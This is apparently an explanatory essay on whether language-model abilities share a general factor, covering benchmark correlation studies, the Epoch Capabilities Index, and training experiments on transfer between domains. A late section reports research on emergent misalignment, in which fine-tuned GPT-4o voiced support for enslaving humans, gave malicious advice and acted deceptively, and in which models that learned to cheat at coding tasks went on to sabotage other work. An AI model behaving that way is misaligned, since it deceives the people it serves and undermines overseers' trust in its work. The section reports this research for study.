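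Principal component analysis summarizes all the columns at once. After rescaling the columns so that each varies equally, the analyst finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component, and its share of the variance is the fraction of the variation in the whole matrix that one number per model can reproduce. The second component does the same for the variation that remains. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. This share is 10 percent for ten uncorrelated benchmarks and 76 percent for ten that all correlate at 0.73. Researchers speak of a general factor when one component accounts for much of the variation and every benchmark has a positive weight on it.

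For comparison, people's scores on different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the human general factor, g, accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

These calculations use only the differences between models. If every model scores zero on a task, that task cannot affect the result. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with a jagged profile of abilities, and with whole fields in which no model can do anything.

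### One factor in most datasets

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. They concluded that the abilities of language models are not monolithic, but the number of factors is hard to determine with almost as many tasks as models. Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-copies from 3,862 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Scores on 12 tests correlated positively and yielded a general factor and a smaller one for specialist knowledge and reading.

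Later data mostly agree with the larger study. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. Benchmarks from the same category correlated at 0.79 and benchmarks from different categories at 0.68. That gap should be much wider if each field needed its own kind of skill. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed scores for 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance.

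*AGC-Bench* (2026) also reports a single factor for creative work. This factor explained 81.5 percent of the variance in the scores of 83 models across six creative domains. It remained after the team statistically removed the part of each score that correlated with abstract reasoning, and it barely changed when they left out storytelling, one of the six domains.

A stricter test is to predict unseen scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23 percent of the matrix. They hid half of a model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, using two numbers per model on top of overall averages. The median error was about 4.6 points. For each of 27 models, they also predicted results from data that predated the model's release plus five of its own scores, with a median error of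 4.8 points. New models have mostly followed the pattern of older ones, which counts against the joint-progress claim. However, the median error can be small even when a few predictions are far off, as they would be for a model with unusually uneven abilities.

In the parts of the matrix with no missing scores, the first component explained 78 to 90 percent of the variance. Those parts are small, ranging from 42 models on four benchmarks to six models on thirteen. Across the whole matrix, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with overall capability.

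These numbers depend partly on which models the studies include. Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped any model with fewer than 15 scores. Stockfish would have one, for chess, and AlphaFold would have one or two, so the matrix excludes the systems that best illustrate specialization. The studies show that abilities rise and fall together among general-purpose language models, on tests that several developers chose to run. Most of these tests have short answers that a program can grade, and few involve physical work or months of effort.

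### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds on these correlations to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't distinguish well between models that all score near zero or near 100 percent, even if their abilities differ greatly, and progress has been so fast that each benchmark is informative only briefly. Epoch AI therefore links about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty through the models tested on more than one of them. This allows it to compare around 200 models, including pairs that were never tested on the same benchmark.

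The formula, as given in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, is

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, the formula predicts 12 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88 percent for GPT-5.

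Epoch AI's index gives each model a single capability score, C. This assumes that capability is one-dimensional, which Epoch AI calls over-simplified, so the index cannot by itself show that it is. The evidence is how well the formula fits the benchmark scores. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90 and the lowest is 0.46, though each benchmark is also used to calculate the index. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

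Epoch also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It rescales all of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether one field is advancing faster than the others. They can still show whether a family of models is unusually good at mathematics for its general level.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

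Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has since declined. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and split those years into periods by the dominant way of building models. His analysis of each period uses four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

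| Period | Models with all four scores | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, developers all built larger networks and trained them on more data until March 2024, so every ability rose together. In the third period they began to specialize, for example by fine-tuning models for code. The last period begins with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

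The fall from 92 to 64 percent is based on only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible with four models and four benchmarks, and calls the result descriptive. As a control, he shuffled the scores within each benchmark, which destroys any real relationship, and recomputed the components. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component still explained 64 percent or more of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. With only four models, chance would produce such a figure more often.

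Adding a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, allows a better-supported comparison between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. The share falls from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models, because each period is too short for a time trend to matter much. Saturation could also cause the fall, since the average score rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, and random variation makes up more of the remaining differences when scores bunch near the ceiling. Fourteen models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

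When Krakauer instead pools models of all periods on the original four benchmarks, the first component explains more than 90 percent of the variance throughout. The matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled in May 2026 consists mostly of reasoning models, and its first component is still dominant, so any fall in the general factor in 2024 did not continue.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, which he reads as hidden trade-offs, such as knowledge against code. Much of this pattern follows arithmetically from removing the component. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to almost zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on another. If the remaining scores added up to exactly zero and had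 equal spread across the five benchmarks, the average correlation would be −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pairs that stay positive are more informative: competition mathematics correlates with graduate science, and school arithmetic correlates with programming.

He most emphasizes a change in the makeup of the general factor, which he calls "the Great Rotation". Adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to the data turns the first component by 6.4 degrees. The component's direction barely changes (the cosine of the angle is 0.99), and removing that one model from the full sample turns it by nearly as much.

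### People and models on the same scales

A single scale works much worse when the comparison includes people as well as models, because no single ranking of difficulty fits both groups. Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

A four-axis extension of Epoch's index, from August 2026, deals with this by giving every test-taker four abilities instead of one. The test-takers include nine tiers of people, from the average human to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the extension adds the weighted abilities together, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The sum, minus the benchmark's difficulty, then goes through the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the index. The four axes that emerge correspond to abstract puzzles such as the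 ARC-AGI tests, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks such as those in the Remote Labor Index, and older question-answering tests.

On scientific knowledge, the best models had passed people at every skill level, but the tests reward broad recall. On one set of four-option graduate science questions, skilled people from outside the field scored 22 percent, below chance, and experts in the field scored 81 percent. On practical tasks, the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. So even though models can be ranked against each other along one dimension, their abilities are very uneven by human standards.

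These placements depend on sparse data and strong assumptions. Scores fill only 6 percent of the matrix, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many arrangements of abilities and weights fit such data equally well, so repeated runs of the analysis settled on different axes until the builders added two assumptions. They required each higher tier of people to be at least as good as the tiers below it on every axis, and they nudged each new model in a family above its predecessor. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human tiers differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The human lead on the older question-answering tests means little, because nobody had run those tests on recent models.

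The four-axis version predicts held-out scores much better than a single number does, which is good evidence that one dimension is too few to describe people and models together. It is poor evidence on whether abilities improve together, because the analysis partly assumes that they do by nudging each release above the previous one.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why one dimension captures so much of the variation among models by looking at what that dimension leaves out. It applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component holds about half the variance, a lower share than in most other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied and include video and computer use. All the benchmarks listed for it have positive weights. A second component, only borderline significant,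 has positive weights on agentic tasks and negative weights on vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague recognized this pattern as a description of Anthropic's Claude models. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Other evidence partly supports this pattern. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's separate dataset, four of the five models that score highest on the second component are also versions of Claude. Competition mathematics is again at the opposite end, but in this dataset web-search tasks are there too. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the strength in software was consistent across most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics may be narrowing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general level.

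Epoch describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models can have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and scores rise together only because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them. Similarly, Ilić and Gignac wrote that their general factor might reflect achievement rather than intelligence, as with a student who has studied for every exam.

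Epoch treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be odd if general improvement were enough. Neither fact is decisive, because training on such data could still improve other abilities. The narrowing gap in mathematics is just as ambiguous, since it may have come from progress elsewhere or from Anthropic working on mathematics directly.

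An invented example shows why correlations cannot settle whether skill in one domain improves skill in another. A company releases five models in a row, spending equally on mathematics and law data for each model and more on both each time. A model trained without this data would score 20 in either subject. Each unit of spending on a subject adds 10 points to the score in that subject and nothing to the other. Each score also varies by a point or two by chance.

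| Model | Budget for each subject | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 29 |
| 2 | 2 | 39 | 42 |
| 3 | 3 | 48 | 50 |
| 4 | 4 | 59 | 58 |
| 5 | 5 | 72 | 71 |

The example assumes no transfer, but its two scores correlate at 0.99, and the first component explains 99 percent of the variance. Someone who saw only the scores would report an almost perfect general factor.

Real data contain the same time trend. Epoch AI notes that some benchmarks have scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. One remedy is to fit a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlate the deviations from those lines. In the invented example, this reduces the correlation from 0.99 to zero. When Krakauer did this with 19 real models and five benchmarks, all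 the correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90 to 77 percent.

So the passage of time does not explain away the general factor. But the contingent reading is still possible, because developers also differ in wealth. Suppose two companies each release a model every year, and one always spends twice as much as the other on both subjects. Removing the yearly trend still leaves the richer company's models ahead in both, so scores in the two subjects correlate even without any transfer.

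Model size offers an explanation that falls between Epoch's two worlds. A larger network can learn more of everything in its training text, so making a model larger raises every score, even if learning law does nothing for mathematics. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often mostly a proxy for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities and those abilities determine the scores. It fitted the data better than the usual factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared.

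### Rankings after equal preparation

Developers prepare their models for particular tests, which complicates all of these comparisons. If every company trains for all the popular benchmarks, the scores will rise together. If companies prepare for different ones, the scores will correlate less than the underlying abilities do. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family's apparent lead over another may come from more training on tasks like those in the test. They propose giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them.

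In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of each of 61 open models for each of 24 benchmarks, 1,464 copies in all. They measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the order of the models with Kendall's tau, which is the proportion of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52 without the fine-tuning, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76 percent of pairs, and 0.76 with it, or about 88 percent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the first component explained 86 percent of the variance, and 93 percent within a single family of models.

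*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for two mathematics benchmarks. Its method uses one worked example and practice on the test questions instead of a labelled training set.

When all the models were given the same training in each subject, those that learned medicine best also tended to learn mathematics best. This counts against the strongest form of the contingent reading. If every ability were acquired separately, the same training in a subject should erase the differences between models in that subject, or leave them unrelated to differences in other subjects. Some quality of the original model helps with all the subjects. Since the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, that quality may largely be size and the amount of earlier training. Much of what looks like specialization, perhaps including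 Claude's second component, may then reflect what each model was trained on.

The result concerns how well a model can learn a subject it is trained on. Each of the 1,464 copies was trained for one benchmark and then tested on it. The study does not measure whether training in one subject improves performance in another, so its results are consistent with Lee's doubt that French literature would help anyone design rockets.

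### An observation that would separate the explanations

In the invented example, only unequal budgets can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the company gives a sixth model seven units of mathematics data and leaves law at five. If each budget helps only its own subject, the mathematics score rises to about 90 and law stays near 70, but if a single ability drives both, law rises too. Published scores seldom allow this comparison because companies do not disclose what they spent on each subject and usually change many things between one model and the next.

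Epoch suggests checking whether a benchmark of something unusual, which no developer has trained for, correlates with general capability. In the deep world, it should. This test needs no such disclosure, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a system whose training data are secret. Tests on which the best models do badly also get the most attention, so the well-known unusual tests are not a fair sample.

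Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists give to patients and healthy volunteers: completing a pattern of figures, searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, as the deep reading predicts. But scores on the picture version of the pattern test barely correlated with that average (0.09). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. Developers may also have trained the models on similar puzzles, since the pattern test dates from the 1930s.

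## Training experiments on transfer between domains

Researchers who control a model's training can directly test the claim that training in one domain adds little to ability in others. They train one copy of the model further on domain A, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on domain B. If the scores on B differ by more than would be expected by chance, the training on A caused the difference.

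Researchers have tested transfer between domains using mathematics, computer code, online shopping, household chores and box-pushing puzzles. Training in one domain often changes ability in others by a lot, so abilities in different domains are not generally independent. But the change is often a loss, and nobody can yet reliably predict whether training will help or hurt.

### Two ways to train a model further

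Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make it more likely to produce a given set of worked answers, word by word. The answers usually come from people or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Many of the experiments below use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model answers each problem several times, and each answer gets a weight:

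weight = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training therefore builds on what the model already does at least occasionally.

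### Mathematics training and the Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. They used four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (such as programming, planning and graduate science), and four tests that need little reasoning. To measure transfer, they first calculated the relative gain on each test, which is the change in score divided by the original score. They then averaged the gains within each group and defined

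Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

One index covers other reasoning tests and another covers non-reasoning tests. If performance in mathematics improves, a positive index means that performance on that group of tests improved too, and a negative index means that it got worse.

The team also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 47,000 mathematics problems. It trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on a larger Qwen model's correct solutions, and another by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct final answer. The scores below are percentages.

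| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
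| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

With reinforcement learning, the relative gains in mathematics were 328, 309, 45 and 21 percent, an average of 176. The gains on the four non-reasoning tests were 182, 9, 1 and 14 percent, an average of 52. The index is the second average as a percentage of the first, which is 29.3 when calculated from the unrounded averages. The same calculation for the fine-tuned copy gives −41.2. Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only fine-tuning damaged the model's other abilities.

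The index is easily distorted, though. Most of the 29.3 comes from CoQA, where the original score was so low that 18 more points count as a gain of 182 percent. Without CoQA, the index would be 4.6. The index also exaggerates losses when the model learns little mathematics. A third copy, fine-tuned on shorter solutions, lost less on the non-reasoning tests than the copy in the table (45 percent compared with 65 percent), but its index was −250 because its mathematics had barely improved.

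In the wider comparison, all nine fine-tuned models had negative indices on the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had positive ones. The training method may not explain all of this difference, because the two groups had different starting points. All six reinforcement-learning models started from raw pretrained models, whereas seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from ones already trained to follow instructions, which had more ability to lose on these tests. On reasoning tests outside mathematics, eight of the nine fine-tuned models had positive indices, so even fine-tuning, the more damaging method, usually carried some benefit from mathematics to subjects such as science and planning.

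Huan and colleagues explain the difference by how much each method changes the original model. They asked both copies to write a resignation email, then checked how the original model would have ranked the words each copy chose. Only 14 tokens had shifted in rank in the reinforcement-learning copy's email, compared with 158 in the fine-tuned copy's, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical argument. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, so it changes mostly what affects the reward, while fine-tuning also teaches the style of whoever wrote the solutions.

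*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the earlier study, split reasoning into five skills: calculation, enumeration, simulation, recall of facts and checking for errors. Reinforcement learning kept the five skills balanced. Fine-tuning often improved one or two but made others, such as simulation, worse than before. Training on mathematics with either method transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks.

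### The same data, two different models

A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on nearly the same mathematics problems. Each model trained for 200 steps.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
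| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse. Whether mathematics helps with planning, for example, can therefore depend on the model, even when the data and method are the same. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, while Qwen was a raw pretrained model. Gemma also gained only 2.5 points on AIME 2024, so it had less new mathematical skill to transfer. But a small gain in mathematics can have large side effects, since Gemma's score on CoQA rose by 26 points.

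The two studies also report different results for Qwen itself. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, its scores on IFEval and HaluEval rose slightly in the 2025 experiment and fell by more than six points in the 2026 one. Its score on ACPBench, a test of planning, rose from 10.7 to 65.4 in the 2025 experiment and from 54.3 to 66.1 in the 2026 one, so the results differ mainly in the score before training. A pretrained model with no further training often has the information needed to answer a question but does not give the answer in the form a grading program expects. Much of the apparent gain in planning in 2025 therefore probably came from the model learning how to answer test questions.

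The strongest evidence of transferred skill in this study comes from comparing two copies of Qwen. Cheng and colleagues trained one on mathematics alone and the other on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems, for the same number of steps. The second copy was better at programming, as expected, but also at mathematics. It scored 46 percent against 33 on AIME 2024, and 25 against 18 on OMEGA, a set of harder problems. Programming practice seems to have improved the model's mathematics more than the mathematics practice it replaced would have. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

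### Choosing among strategies the model already has

To explain such mixed results, Cheng and colleagues describe problem-solving as two steps: choosing a strategy, then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes some strategies more likely, and that preference carries over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that

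chance of a suitable strategy after training = P(favoured and suitable) / P(favoured)

where P is the original model's probability of choosing such a strategy for the new problem.

For example, suppose a model facing a planning problem tries algebra 50 percent of the time, works backwards from the goal 20 percent of the time, and uses exhaustive search 30 percent of the time. Mathematics training eliminates exhaustive search, which raises the share for algebra to 71 percent and for working backwards to 29 percent. The model's chance of success then rises from 50 to 71 percent if only algebra solves the problem, but falls from 30 percent to zero if only exhaustive search does. The model has lost no knowledge in either case. Fine-tuning is riskier in this account because it preserves only the strategies that appear in the demonstrations, even if others would also have worked.

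The team compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, which fits the theory. But 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the original model's 16 attempts had used. Those strategies may be new, or they may have been too rare in the original model to show up in 16 attempts.

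The evidence is mixed when models get many more attempts. Given 1,024 tries at each problem, the original model solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and the trained model solved 25, even though the trained model was twice as likely to succeed on a single try. On BoxNet, a puzzle unlike the training problems, mathematics training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 percent.

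If reinforcement learning mostly selects among strategies a model already has, it cannot transfer much to a field that was rare in pretraining. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reported a pattern like this in an experiment with mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Models trained on puzzles scored about 30 percent on the puzzle test, while training on the other subjects improved puzzle scores little or not at all. The proposed explanation is that puzzles and logic were rare in pretraining, so the model had little relevant skill for other training to bring out. The effects were also asymmetric and depended on the order in which the model was trained on the subjects.

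### Agents in shops, kitchens and laboratories

Transfer matters most to Bostrom's argument in systems that act over many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in four simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (similar tasks in a laboratory), WebShop (an online shop) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They first fine-tuned the model on examples from every environment except Sokoban, then used reinforcement learning in one environment at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

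| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every agent improved greatly at the tasks it was trained on, but all twelve scores in other environments fell. The team reports the WebShop score after ALFWorld training as 30.5 in one place and 17.8 in another, and the lower figure would mean a bigger loss. Similarity between environments did not help. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld more than it resembles a shop or a box puzzle, yet SciWorld scores fell most after training in ALFWorld.

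Liu and colleagues suggest that training environments preserve an agent's other abilities better when they contain a lot of information and require long plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, so they tested the first factor with a simple change, adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training. An agent trained in WebShop with this text completed 25.8 percent of the household tasks, compared with 17.0 percent without it and 21.9 percent before any WebShop training. Reasoning in words also mattered. When the agent trained in ALFWorld had to act without first writing out its thoughts, its success in WebShop fell to 1 percent.

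An experiment from Alibaba found much more transfer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes models that learn to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, for example what a terminal will print after a command. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on terminal data alone. Its prediction score for terminals rose by 14.2 points. Its scores also rose by 11.8 points for web search, 11.5 for software engineering and 5.0 for calls to external tools, although this stage of training included no data from those three domains.

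All four scores measure the same skill, imitating a computer's response, and the starting model had no specific training in it. The gains appeared within ten training steps, which is very fast for learning how search engines behave, so the model may mainly have learned what a good prediction looks like. In a separate test, a model trained only to predict responses, without using any tools, improved as an agent on all seven benchmarks tested, which is harder to explain this way. Its score rose from 33 to 40 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 54 to 65 percent on Claw-Eval, whose tasks were unlike anything in the prediction training. The comparison is with the model before this training, so some of the gain could come from extra reinforcement learning of any kind.

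These two studies differ in almost everything, including model size, so comparing them cannot show why one found losses and the other gains. One plausible reason is the content of the training, since knowing what a command will do helps with many tasks, while a routine for buying the right shirt helps mainly with shopping.

### Learning to study

A model might also acquire a skill for learning other skills. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove theorems with access to a textbook. The model could look at the table of contents, search for keywords and read sections. The training problems came from 132 mathematics textbooks, none on probability or statistics. On problems from books about those two subjects, the share of correct proofs rose from 57 to 87 percent.

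Much of this improvement came from the model getting better at mathematics rather than at studying. Across all the test problems, its accuracy rose from 56 to 72 percent without a textbook and from 52 to 80 percent with one, so having the book lowered accuracy before training but raised it afterwards. The skill transferred well to a neighbouring subject but barely to other kinds of work, with gains of only 1.7 and 2.3 points on two tests of working with long material outside mathematics.

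Even so, Lee's objection that French literature does not help with rockets has less force for a model that can study, because the model can read about rockets when it has to design one. This works only to the extent that someone has written down the relevant knowledge.

### Computer code in pretraining

All of these experiments start with models already trained on a large part of the internet. Pretraining experiments give researchers more control, because they can choose what a model is trained on from the beginning. These experiments usually test whether training on computer code helps with tasks that involve no code.

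In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Compared with training on text alone, their best recipe with code produced relative gains of 8.2 percent in ordinary-language reasoning and 4.2 percent in world knowledge, and a twelvefold improvement in programming. Training on code therefore helped with other tasks, but much less than it helped with programming.

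Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen found a more mixed pattern the same year. They varied the share of code while holding fixed either the total amount of data or the amount of ordinary text. The second design matters because adding code to a fixed total removes text, which could itself hurt performance. More code helped with mathematics and with turning sentences into structured output, but it could hurt performance on tests of grammar and world knowledge.

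In 2025 Abdul Waheed and colleagues tested which properties of code help models by fine-tuning them on code that had been deliberately corrupted in various ways. Damaging the code's structure generally did more harm than damaging its meaning, and pseudocode could work as well as real code. This suggests that models benefit from training on orderly, step-by-step text, which programs supply in large amounts. It would also explain why code helps more with mathematics than with facts.

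### Forgetting

Forgetting is negative transfer from new training to old abilities. It happens because the same parameters serve many tasks. Changing them to improve mathematics can make a model worse at answering questions about a passage, for example, unless the training also includes such questions.

Some forgetting is only superficial. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the Qwen model in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues fell from 42 percent to zero on a science test but rose from 42 to 56 percent on graduate science questions. It therefore cannot have lost its knowledge of science, and more likely stopped answering in the format the first test requires. Such a model would still be useless for the task, but a little further training might repair it.

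The most direct remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested this with models that learned to revise an answer when someone withdraws the evidence for it. Training in one domain improved revision there more than in three others, where the effects were uneven. When the models then trained on the four domains in turn, they improved overall, but without the old examples they sometimes got worse at earlier domains. Liu and colleagues found that their initial fine-tuning protected skills in the three environments it included against later forgetting, but made skill in Sokoban, which it left out, more vulnerable.

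Larger models seem to forget less, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only two pairs of models. In the comparison by Huan and colleagues, one fine-tuning recipe gave an index of −166 on the non-reasoning tests with a seven-billion-parameter model and −37 with a 32-billion-parameter one. A second recipe gave −35 with the smaller model and −25 with the larger, so both larger models still got worse on these tests. Fine-tuning on 232,000 examples from many subjects, including chemistry and business, also caused a loss, with an index of −57, while reinforcement learning on the same material gave +39.

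Forgetting is a manageable problem for a company that trains on everything at once, because it can include examples of every ability it wants to preserve. It matters more if a system strong in one area could train itself in another, because the system would also need to check that it was not losing other abilities.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

Training can also change how a model behaves towards people, and these changes can spread much further than skill does. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code had security flaws that the reply did not mention. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. On a selected set of questions it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The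 team named this emergent misalignment.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same code but did not become malicious in other domains, which shows that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause that behavior. The result depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

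Later studies support this explanation. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it produced misbehaviour, and training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the same effect by training models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice. To train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalize changes in its behaviour on other topics, which suggests that general malice is easier to learn than malice confined to one topic. Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to sabotage other work, and that telling them during training that cheating was acceptable largely kept the misbehaviour from spreading.

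Broad misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence that skills transfer broadly. GPT-4o could already write like a villain because its training text contains many examples. Fine-tuning on insecure code only had to make that character more likely. It could not have taught the model to design rockets, because insecure code does not contain the necessary knowledge. According to the theory of strategy selection, narrow training can have wide effects by changing which existing abilities a model uses, but this does not give the model abilities it lacks.

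### Transfer in people

Psychologists call transfer near when the new task closely resembles the one practised, and far when it does not. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of shapes and found that the skill carried over poorly to other shapes and sizes. They concluded that practising one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

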